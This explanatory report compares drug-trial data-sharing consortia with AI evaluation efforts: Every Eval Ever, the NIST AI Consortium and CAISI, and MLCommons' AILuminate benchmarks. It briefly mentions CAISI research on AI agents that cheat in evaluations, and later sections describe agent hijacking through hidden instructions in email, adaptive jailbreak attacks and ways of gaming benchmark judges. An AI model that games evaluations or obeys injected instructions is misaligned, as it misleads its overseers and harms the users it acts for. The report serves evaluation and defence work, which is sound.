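How much work a standard format takes depends mostly on when a company starts using it. Enrique Aviles of C-Path told Alzforum that collecting data in the standard format from the beginning "requires no more effort than doing it any other way". That was probably optimistic, since the survey *Current Status, Challenges, and Opportunities Associated With Implementing Clinical Data Interchange Standards* lists tasks including designing the forms, writing programs to transform the data, documenting each file and checking that everything conforms.

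Converting data from a finished trial is harder, as the coalition's members had found. Eric Siemers of Eli Lilly told Alzforum that companies "can't just flip a switch". Karpen and colleagues at C-Path say that some old records exist only on paper in storage, and that after a merger companies may lose track of data or of the people who understand them. In those cases, which they call rare, conversion may cost more than the shared data are worth.

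Companies deciding whether to adopt CDISC's standards wanted financial estimates. CDISC therefore set out to estimate the cost of implementing them, with support from the drug industry's trade association and the consultancy Gartner, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *CDISC Standards Enabling Reuse Without Rework*.

Some of the savings go to the regulator. *Enabling Integration of Alzheimer Disease (AD) Prevention Study* (2018), a C-Path document, credits CDISC's standards with making the FDA's combined analyses of trial data about 40 percent more efficient, though C-Path is not a neutral source because it helped create the Alzheimer's standard. The companies do most of the work of converting the data, which helps explain why ten years of encouragement were not enough.

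### What an AI record must contain

A row in an AI results table often has only a model's name, a benchmark and a percentage. Like the entries in the memory example, it cannot be interpreted safely without more information. To combine results from different laboratories, an analyst needs at least the following.

| Field | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Model version | A developer can update a model without changing its product name. |
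| Prompt | Different instructions or examples can change the answers. |
| Tools and scaffold | A scaffold is the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. |
| Sampling settings | The temperature, for example, controls how much randomness there is in the model's choice of words. |
| Number of attempts | A model that gets several tries will usually solve more tasks. |
| Token budget | Tokens are the pieces of text a model reads and writes, so this limits how long it can work. |
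| Scorer | An answer key, a program and another AI model may disagree about the same response. |
| Item-level outputs | These are the response and score for each item, which let others check the total or recalculate it. |

*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) notes that the same model can produce different outputs when different companies host it or when it runs on different software. It recommends recording who ran the evaluation, because a developer testing its own model has different incentives from an outside evaluator.

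### When two scores cannot be compared

Suppose two companies test their models on the same 100 software bugs, with the same tools and scoring program. Company A reports 70 percent and Company B reports 55 percent.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per bug | 5, and one success is enough | 1 |
| Token budget per attempt | 500,000 | 50,000 |
| Reported score | 70% | 55% |

Company A's model always fixes 40 of the bugs and never fixes 15. It has a 20 percent chance of fixing each of the other 45 on any attempt. With five attempts, its chance of fixing each of those 45 at least once is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent, so it fixes about 30 of them, for a total of about 70. With one attempt, it would fix about 9 of them and score about 49 percent, which is lower than Company B's score.

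If Company A has kept a record of every attempt, an analyst can count only the first attempts. If the record also shows how many tokens each attempt used, the analyst can discard successes that needed more than 50,000. This gives a rough idea of how A's model would perform under B's conditions, although the model might work differently if told its budget is small. Doing the reverse would require running the test again, because B's records do not show what its model would have done with more tokens or attempts.

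Researchers have reported scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 for Meta's LLaMA 65B model on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The difference came from the harness, the software that gives a model the questions and scores its answers.

Evaluation programs sometimes differ only in their arithmetic. For example, perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. Some programs average the model's errors over tokens and others over words. Batzner and colleagues calculated both versions from the same errors for two models.

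| | Perplexity per token | Perplexity per word |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 10.86 | 12.29 |
| Llama-2-7B | 5.47 | 8.79 |

Llama's perplexity is 50 percent lower than OPT's when calculated per token, but only 28 percent lower when calculated per word. The per-token figures exaggerate Llama's advantage because the two models divide text into tokens differently. An analyst who knows the number of tokens and words can convert one figure into the other.

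Nobody can correct a score for the scaffold by adding or subtracting a fixed number of points. On CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether an AI agent can reproduce published research, Batzner and colleagues tested two scaffolds, Claude Code and CORE-Agent, with two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus. Claude Code cost less than CORE-Agent with both models, but it raised one model's accuracy substantially and lowered the other's.

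### AI formats in 2025 and 2026

Evaluators already have software that records many of these details. The UK AI Security Institute released Inspect, an open framework for running evaluations, in 2024. Inspect writes a log of each run that includes its settings and the model's response to each item. But two other widely used harnesses, HELM and the LM Evaluation Harness, write results in formats incompatible with Inspect's and with each other's.

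Croissant, a format from the industry association MLCommons, describes machine-learning datasets, so it can identify the questions in a benchmark but does not record how a particular model answered them.

The EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers, created Every Eval Ever to bring evaluation results together. It has a common format, a public database and programs that convert logs from Inspect, HELM and the LM Evaluation Harness. About 40 researchers gave structured feedback on the design and roughly 110 more commented informally. Each record includes who ran the evaluation, which model they tested, the settings, and how to read the score, including whether a higher number is better. A companion file can hold the prompts and responses for each item and an agent's tool use.

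By 4 May 2026 the database had more than 200,000 results, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. Contributors had drawn them from 31 formats. Most records lack the settings needed to compare scores. The table shows how often contributors could fill in some of the fields, averaged across the 31 formats.

| Field | Filled in |
|---|---|
| Model name | 100% |
| Link to the benchmark's source | 96% |
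| Type of score | 77% |
| Number of samples | 30% |
| Platform that ran the model | 27% |
| Temperature | 23% |
| Maximum number of tokens | 23% |

These averages weight small and large formats equally. When Batzner and colleagues instead weighted every result equally, the platform was missing or marked as unknown in 98 percent of cases, and a conversion program cannot recover a setting that nobody recorded.

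The EvalEval Coalition deliberately accepts incomplete records because strict rules would exclude many existing results. It also keeps conflicting results, including both of LLaMA's MMLU scores, and shows how they differ. This makes sense for a library, but it puts little pressure on evaluators to report more. The FDA could refuse to consider a drug whose data were in the wrong format, whereas the coalition depends on volunteers. Batzner and colleagues acknowledge that AI companies may continue to withhold settings for their commercial models. The researchers work at universities, nonprofits and companies such as IBM and Hugging Face, and one works at Meta, but none lists OpenAI, Anthropic or Google as an employer.

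They say nobody had built such a database before because, although everyone needs the infrastructure, no single organisation gains enough from it to build it alone. Woodcock and Woosley give a similar account of drug testing.

Replacing the Alzheimer's coalition's records would have required years of expensive new trials, whereas a simple AI test is cheap to repeat as long as the model is still available. Costs do add up across many tests. Batzner and colleagues conservatively estimate that repeating the runs in the database would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and that including agents, repeated runs and human scoring could raise the cost by orders of magnitude. Still, helping researchers find out why results disagree may be a stronger reason to share AI records than saving money.

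Batzner and colleagues repeated HELM's published tests of three models on 14 benchmarks. On one benchmark, the two runs used different examples because a change in the data-processing software had altered the order of the examples. On another, the published responses from a model called Pythia were blank and scored zero, while the new run produced real answers with low scores. Average scores alone would have hidden both problems. The records did not always show why results differed, especially when they lacked details of how the model had been run.

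Batzner and colleagues also mention newer projects with related aims. Eval Factsheets (2025) gives evaluators a structured way to describe an evaluation. Harbor (2026) is a framework for running agents in containers, which are isolated software environments.

### Does the standard have to come first?

The Alzheimer's coalition seems to have needed a common data format, but it started combining records before the standard was finished. Neville and colleagues argue that nobody could have built the coalition's trial simulator by comparing the results of mismatched studies. The coalition began combining records before it asked CDISC for help, and it fixed the dataset for its model in September 2010, the year before CDISC published the first version of the standard. Combining real files showed the developers which differences the standard had to handle.

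The coalition also had a particular use for the data. The FDA has tried working with and without a particular use in mind, according to slides on the National Academies website. In one project, the agency set out to convert 101 old trials to CDISC formats without first choosing a scientific question. In another, it started with a question and used any data that would help answer it, converted or not. Analysts who start with a question can tell which fields they need and which they can leave for later.

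Agreeing on a format too early could also make a poor measure harder to replace. Once researchers have years of results from one test, switching to a better test makes the old results less useful. Virginia Buckles, who worked on a long-term study of inherited Alzheimer's disease, told Alzforum that changing the study's tests and data collection might prevent her group from using its initial measurements. She was talking about changing a study's methods, but a standard built around those methods would give researchers another reason to keep them.

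Every Eval Ever faces a version of this risk. Its developers included a field only if at least one evaluation system or published result already reported it and most contributors thought it necessary. That keeps the format practical, but a useful measurement that nobody reports yet has no field of its own. Evaluators can put extra information in a general section, where it will be harder to compare.

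A common data format can be revised as research changes. CDISC's first Alzheimer's standard concentrated on mild to moderate dementia, and its second added brain scans and other measures when researchers turned to earlier stages of the disease. The revision took two years, which would be a long time in AI.

A data format is less likely to preserve a bad measure if it standardizes how people record a test without prescribing which test they use. AI developers could agree now to record the number of attempts, the token budget and the response to each item, even if they still disagree about which benchmarks are good. Those records would also help them settle that disagreement, because a benchmark's faults are much easier to find in individual answers than in an average score.

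## The NIST AI Consortium: a government convener with more than 280 members

Many AI developers already belong to a consortium on AI testing, hosted since 2024 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and could use it to agree on how to record their tests. NIST, a US government agency, keeps the country's official time and has long set standards for encryption and mobile phones, according to The National's *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026). It sells no AI systems and does not regulate the companies that do. The consortium has more than ten times as many members as C-Path's Alzheimer's coalition had at its start, but it has much less public work to show.

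### Two changes of name

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that set priorities for NIST. Three days later NIST published a request for outside help in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. The notice, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), listed nine tasks for the new group, including work on benchmarks for potentially harmful capabilities, environments for testing systems, and guidance on red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses). The notice did not rank the tasks, just as the FDA had not ranked its 76 projects, and it set no deadlines.

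NIST had received more than 600 letters of interest by mid-January 2024, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023). The consortium started the next month with more than 200 members, as announced in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces First-Ever Consortium Dedicated to AI Safety*. NIST's first membership list (2024) included Amazon, Anthropic and Apple, as well as Bank of America, a business school and a trade union federation's technology institute. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI are also members, according to the news site MeriTalk. Membership had passed 290 by December 2024, but in 2026 NIST gave the total as "more than 280" and did not explain the difference.

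The consortium belonged to the US AI Safety Institute, a new unit inside NIST. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He described the change as a move away from regulation "used under the guise of national security", according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. A month later, in its AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told NIST to convene the consortium to develop a new science of AI measurement.

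NIST had closed the consortium to new members and expected to reopen it in 2025, but it did not call for new members until 29 May 2026, when it also renamed the group the NIST AI Consortium and revised its scope. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* described the announcement as the first news of the group in some time. NIST's Federal Register notice (2026) described the research as ongoing. But NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, published that July, said activities would "resume in earnest" in August, which suggests that members had been doing little. By then, 20 months had passed since their first in-person meeting.

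### What members sign

To join, an organisation first fills in a web form, which NIST estimates takes about five minutes. It describes its expertise, the role it wants and any data, products or services it would use. Foreign organisations can apply but individuals cannot. NIST screens the applicants and selects from those with complete letters on a first-come, first-served basis.

An organisation that is accepted must sign a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a contract for joint research with a federal agency. NIST expects members to contribute technical expertise, models, data or products, computing infrastructure, or space for workshops. In its invitation, NIST seeks organisations that can offer "expertise, products, data, and/or models", so a company can apparently join by providing experts without sharing its data. Joining is free, according to PolicyRisk's *NIST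 Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026), a summary of the 2026 notice. Members of SEMATECH and of C-Path's kidney consortium had to pay.

Neither the Federal Register notices nor NIST's FAQs explain who owns joint results or whether one member may see what another has given to NIST, the terms that would matter most to a company with something valuable to share. They are clear only that letters of interest should contain no proprietary information, because NIST will not protect it. The older FAQs refer readers to the consortium agreement for the rules on intellectual property, and NIST offers a template of that agreement to applicants who qualify.

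NIST has been more open about a 2026 amendment that limits what members can say. A member may publish one approved description of the consortium and may repost NIST's own announcements. Anyone planning an opinion article must send NIST the draft for clearance. Some of this is sensible, since companies might otherwise advertise their membership as a government endorsement. The approved wording includes a disclaimer that NIST does not endorse any product. But the rule also stops members from telling outsiders what the groups are doing.

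In 2023 NIST promised that the consortium's work would be "open and transparent". Those words are missing from the version of that sentence on its membership page in October 2026. According to the page, members receive the full list of activities, with their goals and outcomes.

Another rule could slow the work. Each member's agreement must name everyone who helps that member with consortium research, even informally or briefly. New people cannot take part until NIST has returned a signed amendment. The Biomarkers Consortium solved a similar problem with an agreement that covered each organisation as a whole. NIST's approach gives it tighter control over who sees the work, but requires paperwork whenever an engineer needs advice from a colleague who isn't yet named.

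### Six task groups

The relaunched consortium has six task groups, which NIST described in its May announcement.

| Task group | Intended product |
|---|---|
| Testing, Evaluation, Verification and Validation Zero Drafts | Early drafts of standards for checking whether a system meets its design requirements and suits its intended use |
| Annotation for AI Risks and Validity | A tool kit for assessing risks and impacts, for use in ARIA, a NIST testing programme |
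| AI Evaluation and Measurement Methods | A prioritised account of the gaps, barriers and open questions in evaluation science |
| Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL) | Ways to deal with misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and attacks, so that intelligence analysts can use language models |
| AI Documentation Cards | Standard templates for describing datasets, models, systems and tests |
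| Chemical and Biological Security | Shared insights on measuring and evaluating AI in this area |

Much of this continues work that NIST or its partners had already begun. BENGAL is a joint effort with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. The chemical and biological group existed in the old consortium. Before the relaunch, NIST had also published outlines of two "zero drafts", one on testing and one on documenting datasets and models. A zero draft is a preliminary text that NIST prepares with outside comments and then gives to private standards organisations, which can change or ignore it.

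The documentation templates are the item on the list most like the narrow, usable tools that served the drug consortia well. A template that required the settings used to produce each score would prevent many false comparisons between companies. BENGAL at least has a definite user. The measurement-methods group's task is much looser, because listing open questions does not commit anyone to answering them.

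None of the six groups has an equivalent of qualification. NIST does not decide which models may be sold, so a developer that adopts its template gets no assurance about how a regulator will treat the results. The approved public statement specifies that NIST does not evaluate commercial products under the consortium. A developer might still adopt a NIST method because customers or courts respect it, but that incentive is weaker and less certain.

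### What the consortium has produced

The best public account of the consortium's early work comes from its first in-person meeting, at the University of Maryland in December 2024. By then its members had been working on generative AI risk management, synthetic content, evaluations, red-teaming, and model safety and security. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting* summarises three presentations. One concerned a voluntary template for organisations to report how they manage the risks of generative AI. Another gave lessons on testing whether models could help someone misuse chemistry or biology, and the third assessed safeguards against misuse.

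FedScoop reported in 2026 that NIST had not published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. That criticism is slightly too harsh, because there is a summary of the 2024 meeting, but the summary is only a few paragraphs long and does not show whether any company has used the reporting template or changed a test because of the lessons on biology.

NIST and CAISI have produced much more under their own names. The table uses the December 2024 summary and the slides that NIST (2026) prepared in March 2026.

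| Work | Who presented or produced it |
|---|---|
| Findings on a voluntary template for reporting risk management | Consortium members |
| Lessons on testing for chemical and biological misuse | Consortium members |
| Assessment of safeguards against misuse | Consortium members |
| Draft guidelines for automated evaluations | CAISI |
| Experiments on hijacking AI agents, with published code | CAISI |
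| Research on agents that cheat in evaluations | CAISI |
| Reports on the Chinese company DeepSeek's models | CAISI |
| Publications on statistical models for evaluations and on monitoring systems after release | NIST |
| Outlines of two zero drafts | NIST |

The hijacking experiments are an example of evaluation science that CAISI did without the consortium. An AI agent that manages someone's email may read a message containing hidden instructions from an attacker and obey them. To try such attacks without harming anyone, CAISI built a replica of Google's office software and used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic files. A fixed set of attacks can make a model look safer than it is, because real attackers adapt. CAISI later built a system that generates attacks, keeps the more successful ones and varies them, and measures how much effort it takes to break each model.

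Consortium members may have influenced some of this work, for example by commenting on drafts. Anyone could comment on CAISI's draft guidelines for automated evaluations, though, so a company did not need to join a consortium to do so. The March slides do not credit the consortium with any of CAISI's publications, and they list a "re-envisioned" consortium among future plans.

### No sign of a common pool

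In its founding notice, NIST invited members to contribute data and models, so it had the authority to create a shared collection of test results. NIST's notices, FAQs, meeting summary and slides contain no evidence that any member has put test data or model results into a common pool. A private pool could exist, since NIST shares its full list of activities only with members. But a pool of any size would be worth announcing, and neither NIST nor the journalists who covered the relaunch mentioned one.

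The slides do describe some sharing with CAISI. Under research and data-transfer agreements, CAISI can get access to private benchmarks and share versions that it has improved. The partners include METR, RAND, the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity group SecureBio. The same row also lists the 290-odd consortium members, but the slides don't show whether any of them has supplied a benchmark. A company that gives CAISI access to its benchmark may not have shown it to rivals.

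ARIA, the testing programme that one of the task groups supports, collects data under a separate data transfer agreement, which each organisation signs when it enters an application. NIST's *ARIA Data Transfer Agreement Reference* provides for contractors to receive and anonymise the organisation's non-proprietary data and logs of how testers used the application. These logs could become a useful set of records, but they come from tests that NIST organised, whereas the Alzheimer's coalition combined records that companies already held.

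NIST is also building its own test sets. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reported in July that the agency would grade models in selected areas with exclusive data. This way NIST doesn't have to persuade companies to share their data, but it has to pay for material that developers might already have.

### The testing agreements

Developers give the government their most sensitive material under separate agreements with CAISI. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements in 2024, when CAISI was still the AI Safety Institute. Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024) reported that the institute would get access to new models before and after release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic and OpenAI had renegotiated theirs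 to fit the AI Action Plan. The site said all five "major frontier labs" were taking part, but it did not count Meta among them.

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply a version with its safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can find out what a criminal could get from the model if the safeguards failed. Testers would learn little about this from a model that refuses every question about making a pathogen. Developers also waive their terms of service so that CAISI can try to break the safeguards without violating a contract.

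Experts from other parts of government help through a task force that CAISI chairs. By May 2026, it had participants from more than ten agencies, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. Some testing can take place in classified settings.

Under this arrangement, CAISI works with each developer separately. Suppose it gives the same hacking test to models from two rivals. Both score 90 percent, but one of them fails badly on a harder exercise. CAISI can see that the first test was too easy to tell the models apart. Each developer sees only its own results, so neither can work this out unless CAISI tells them. If the results were pooled, both developers could discover the flaw themselves and check whether it affected other tests.

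The FDA was in much the same position with failed drugs before the consortia formed. CAISI can put general lessons into its guidelines, and NIST lists better evaluation methods as one purpose of sharing results confidentially. Some of this secrecy is hard to avoid for hazardous tests. It would be unwise, for example, to circulate a model's answers about nerve agents in a consortium whose members include a bank and a business school. According to PolicyRisk, NIST may set up separate consortium groups for national security research, with stricter rules and members that NIST chooses.

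In March 2026, CAISI also began working with the nonprofit OpenMined on technical methods for evaluating AI systems while keeping data confidential (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*).

### Away from safety, or towards measurement

The National and FedScoop both interpreted the consortium's new name as part of the Trump administration's move away from Biden-era safety policies. NIST presented the change as an expansion, with more attention to measurement, innovation and adoption.

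Changes in the expertise that NIST wants from members support the first reading. In 2023 NIST listed 17 kinds. By October 2026 it had added one, security vulnerabilities, and removed seven: safety, trustworthy AI, responsible AI, red-teaming, fairness, socio-technical methods, and how people and AI work together. Red-teaming and synthetic content were also among the consortium's five areas of work in 2024. Neither has its own task group now, although PolicyRisk lists the authentication of digital content among the areas the consortium may still cover.

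Measurement was the consortium's purpose from the start. The 2023 and 2026 notices both promise a "new measurement science" and describe its product in almost the same words, as proven, scalable and interoperable techniques and metrics. The main difference is the stated aim, which changed from promoting safe and trustworthy AI to promoting the development and use of AI. Some safety work has continued under the new name. NIST restarted the chemical and biological group, and BENGAL covers misinformation even though the AI Action Plan directed NIST to delete that word from its guidance on managing AI risks. Tom's Hardware judged that CAISI's main job, testing models for dangerous capabilities, had also stayed largely the same after CAISI was renamed.

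So NIST has dropped much of the work on fairness and social effects but kept the work on weapons and security. A developer worried about catastrophic misuse has therefore lost less than a cut to "safety" work might suggest. The new goals unrelated to measurement may cause more trouble. NIST now wants the consortium to promote the use of American AI technology, and a host that wants products to sell well has some reason to prefer tests that make them look good, even if it makes none of them itself. C-Path avoided that pressure because of how it was originally funded.

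A government host can also change direction with little warning. NIST tells applicants that the consortium's activities may change with government priorities. On the October 2026 membership page, NIST has replaced "AI" with "super intelligence" almost throughout, including in the list of expertise. The page does not define the term or report a finished product from any of the six groups.

Relations between the government and individual members can also affect the work. Collin Burns, who had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, lost his job as CAISI's director after four days in 2026. Tom's Hardware cited a Washington Post report that White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. The Pentagon had designated the company a supply chain risk in March, after Anthropic refused to relax its limits on autonomous weapons. Anthropic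 kept its testing agreement with CAISI throughout, which suggests that the two sides could keep the dispute separate from the technical work. Still, a company in that position might hesitate to voluntarily share results with a government host.

CAISI's separation from the White House has since become less clear. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not published it. By November, CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that its staff were informally reporting to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence.

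## MLCommons: an industry body that runs a shared safety benchmark

The NIST consortium has little finished work to show, but MLCommons has published safety grades for chatbots since December 2024. Its benchmark, AILuminate, sends each chatbot thousands of prompts that a malicious or vulnerable person might type, then counts the answers that break a common set of rules. Staff from Google, Meta and NVIDIA helped to design it, which makes it one of the clearest examples of AI rivals building an evaluation together. MLCommons paid outside suppliers to produce the prompts, whereas C-Path's drug companies pooled data they already had.

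### From chip speed to chatbot safety

MLCommons grew out of MLPerf, a group that began testing the speed of machine-learning systems in 2018. Hardware vendors could publish their own speed claims, but buyers could not compare claims based on different tasks, so a vendor with a fast chip stood to gain from common rules that buyers trusted. Official review adds to that trust, and under MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines*, a vendor that skips it must disclose that its result is unverified.

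The organisers changed the rules as the technology changed. For one early round, described in MLPerf's *Press Releases*, they raised the quality that a model had to reach in three tests, which made those tests take longer. They also suspended a test of recommendation software while they prepared a larger one. After adjusting for the new rules, the same machines still ran substantially faster than in the previous round.

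Speed results are easier to agree on than safety results because speed can be timed, while someone has to judge whether an answer is harmful. Developers who know the test prompts can also train a model to refuse those prompts and little else.

MLCommons became a nonprofit in 2020 and now has more than 125 members. It built its safety benchmark, AILuminate, with the AI Verify Foundation, a nonprofit that develops testing tools (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, *AILUMINATE*, 2025). Anyone could join the working group, and volunteers led its eight teams. The group made design decisions, such as which hazards to cover, by consensus. MLCommons' contractors made most business and infrastructure decisions.

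### What the benchmark asks

AILuminate v1.0 covers 12 hazard categories. Five involve physical harm: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and weapons of mass harm such as nerve gas. Another five are nonviolent crimes, hate, privacy, defamation and intellectual property. The last two, sexual content and specialised advice, are hazards only in some settings, such as an app for children.

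In most categories, a chatbot may describe a harmful act but may not enable, encourage or endorse it. It may repeat common knowledge about a crime, but it breaks the rules if it assembles available facts into a plan of action. It may write a story in which a bank robber urges an accomplice on. For medical, legal, financial and electoral advice, the judges check for a disclaimer but not for accuracy, so wrong medical advice can pass if the chatbot tells the user to consult a doctor.

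The prompts imitate "naive" users, who ask for harmful help outright, and "knowledgeable" users, who try simple tricks such as claiming to be a safety researcher. Three suppliers, chosen from more than 25 candidates, each produced about a third of the prompts. MLCommons drew two sets of 12,000 prompts at random from the same pool, each with 1,000 per hazard. Developers can practise on one set, while the official set stays hidden. A chatbot should do about equally well on both, so a much better practice score would suggest that its developer had tuned it to the practice prompts.

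MLCommons's description of the 24,000 prompts as "human-authored" is not entirely accurate. Suppliers had to record whether a language model had generated any part of a prompt, and *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) lists AILuminate among the benchmarks that deliberately used language models to produce prompts. Using a language model this way could favour or penalise models related to it.

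Developers can run the benchmark in four ways, according to MLCommons' *Technical Users*.

| Test | Prompts | Judge | Can the developer publish the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demo | 1,200, public | Open-source model | No |
| Offline practice | 12,000, on request | Open-source model | No |
| Online practice | 12,000 | MLCommons' private judge | No |
| Official | 12,000, hidden | MLCommons' private judge | Yes |

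Developers can see how the judge classified individual answers in the demo and practice tests, but after an official test they receive only a report of the grades. In its launch announcement, carried by AIwire (2024), MLCommons said that none of the models it graded had advance knowledge of the prompts or access to the judge.

### A panel of models as the judge

Human raters would take too long to read 12,000 answers from every chatbot, so AILuminate uses several language models together to assess them. Some are "guard" models, designed to detect unsafe text, which MLCommons has trained further for this task. Others are general-purpose models with detailed instructions. Using several models reduces the risk that one will favour chatbots from its own developer.

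To train the judges, MLCommons collected several chatbots' answers to practice prompts, had three people rate each answer, and used the majority rating. People also check a small share of the official answers. MLCommons keeps secret which judges it uses, their training data and the rule for combining their votes. A developer with a copy of the panel could use it as a filter, block every answer it rated unsafe, and get a perfect score for a chatbot that was not perfectly safe.

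The judges can make two kinds of error: passing a harmful answer or flagging an acceptable one. Requiring a judge to be more confident before it calls an answer safe makes the first error rarer and the second more common. MLCommons chose to miss as few harmful answers as possible, and Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the panel therefore has a "high" rate of false alarms. But in a questionnaire at the end of the same paper, MLCommons affirms that the panel reliably keeps false alarms low. These statements are hard to reconcile, and the paper's text gives no figure for either error. Users of AILuminate need to know the judges' sensitivity and specificity, which C-Path's kidney group published for KIM-1.

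### Working out a grade

A chatbot's score is the percentage of its answers that break the rules. MLCommons turns this into a grade by comparing it with a reference score from "accessible" systems, which have fewer than 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and relatively open weights. The reference score is the worse of the scores from the two accessible systems with the fewest violations.

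Suppose the two best accessible systems give 192 and 240 violating answers to the 12,000 official prompts. The reference is then 240, or 2 percent, and the published rule produces these boundaries.

| Grade | Rule | Violating answers in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 0.1 percent or less | 12 or fewer |
| Very Good | Up to 0.5 times the reference | 13 to 120 |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times | 121 to 359 |
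| Fair | From 1.5 to just under 3 times | 360 to 719 |
| Poor | 3 times or more | 720 or more |

A chatbot with 300 violating answers has a rate of 2.5 percent, which is 1.25 times the reference, so it is graded Good. If small open models improve and the reference falls to 1 percent, the same chatbot's rate will be 2.5 times the reference, and its grade will drop to Fair. The benchmark therefore becomes stricter as those models become safer, but no grade except Excellent corresponds to a fixed level of danger. MLCommons' FAQ, *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, describes Good as the "minimum acceptable level of safety", which is true only in comparison with other models.

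Ghosh and colleagues argue that false alarms affect grades much less than they affect scores, because they also affect the reference systems. A hypothetical example shows the limits of that argument. Suppose the panel misses 10 percent of violating answers and wrongly flags 2 percent of acceptable ones.

| | True violation rate | Measured rate | True ratio and grade | Measured ratio and grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
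| Reference | 2.0% | 3.8% | 1 | 1 |
| Safer chatbot | 1.0% | 2.9% | 0.5, Very Good | 0.77, Good |
| Less safe chatbot | 6.5% | 7.7% | 3.25, Poor | 2.05, Fair |

The false alarms move every chatbot's result closer to the reference, which lowers the safer one by a grade and raises the less safe one by a grade. They could also make the top grade impossible to earn, because with these error rates a chatbot that never broke the rules would still get a measured score of 2 percent, 20 times the limit for Excellent. None of the 13 systems in the first round earned an Excellent, and outsiders would need the panel's real error rates to tell how much of that was due to the chatbots themselves.

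MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* rates Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Phi 3.5 MoE and Google's Gemma 2 9b Very Good. Those rated Good include Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Gemma is small and open enough to count as accessible, and its grade means it had at most half as many violations as the reference system. If MLCommons had used the best accessible system as its reference instead of the second best, every chatbot rated Good would have had more violations than the reference, and some might have dropped to Fair or Poor.

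### What a good grade leaves out

AILuminate tests one prompt and one answer at a time. It does not test whether a chatbot gradually gives in over a long conversation, or whether repeated exchanges harm a vulnerable user. It also does not imitate an expert attacker who learns from each refusal. PRISM Eval, a company that MLCommons commissioned to study such attacks, raised the success rate of its prompts from 8 percent to 78 percent in fewer than five rounds of adjustment. Techniques that worked on one chatbot were often less effective on others, so a fixed list of prompts may miss the attacks that work best on a particular model.

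The benchmark also does not measure social bias or whether answers are useful. A chatbot that refused every request would do very well, although MLCommons considers such systems outliers. The rules are written in American English to fit US cultural norms, and there was no public comment period.

The grades for individual hazards are less precise than the overall grade, because MLCommons categorizes each violation by the prompt rather than the answer. If a prompt about defamation leads a chatbot to explain how to commit fraud, the answer counts against its defamation grade. Some comparisons are also uneven, because a commercial chatbot may have safety filters around the model, while an open model may run without the filters its developer recommends.

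Version 1.1 added French. A Chinese version has reached v0.5, and a Hindi one is in development. In *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*, MLCommons reports totals of 59,624 prompts and 109 models for the whole family of benchmarks, including tests with images.

### The jailbreak results

MLCommons has since released a draft benchmark for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Testers first give a chatbot ordinary harmful requests to set a baseline, which for text uses the 1,200 public demo prompts. They then apply known attack techniques and measure how much worse the chatbot does. MLCommons calls this difference the "Resilience Gap".

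MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* gives text results for 39 systems. Under attack, 35 of them dropped in grade, 29 by one level and six by two. Five of those six fell from Good to Poor. The other four systems kept their grades, but MLCommons says none of the 39 had a jailbreak score equal to its safety score.

A chatbot can give harmful answers to more than one prompt in five and still get a Good on this test. The results page lists upper limits for violating answers of 7.7 percent for Very Good, 23.1 percent for Good and 46.3 percent for Fair, which implies that the reference broke the rules about 15.4 percent of the time. No system did better than Good under attack.

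MLCommons withheld the names of all 39 systems. The results still show that jailbreaks are a problem across the industry, and each developer could use its own result to improve its product. But a company choosing a chatbot cannot match the results to products, as buyers could with MLPerf.

### Replacing stale prompts

Even a hidden prompt is less useful if every new model handles it well. In April 2026, MLCommons announced a system for replacing prompts when their results show they have gone stale, instead of waiting for a scheduled update. It had already reserved some prompts for this purpose.

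The method draws on item response theory, which test designers use for exams such as the SAT. The theory uses many people's answers to estimate how difficult each question is, how well it separates stronger candidates from weaker ones, and how able each candidate is. It represents the chance of a correct answer as a curve that rises with ability, so a question with a nearly flat curve is of little use for measuring ability.

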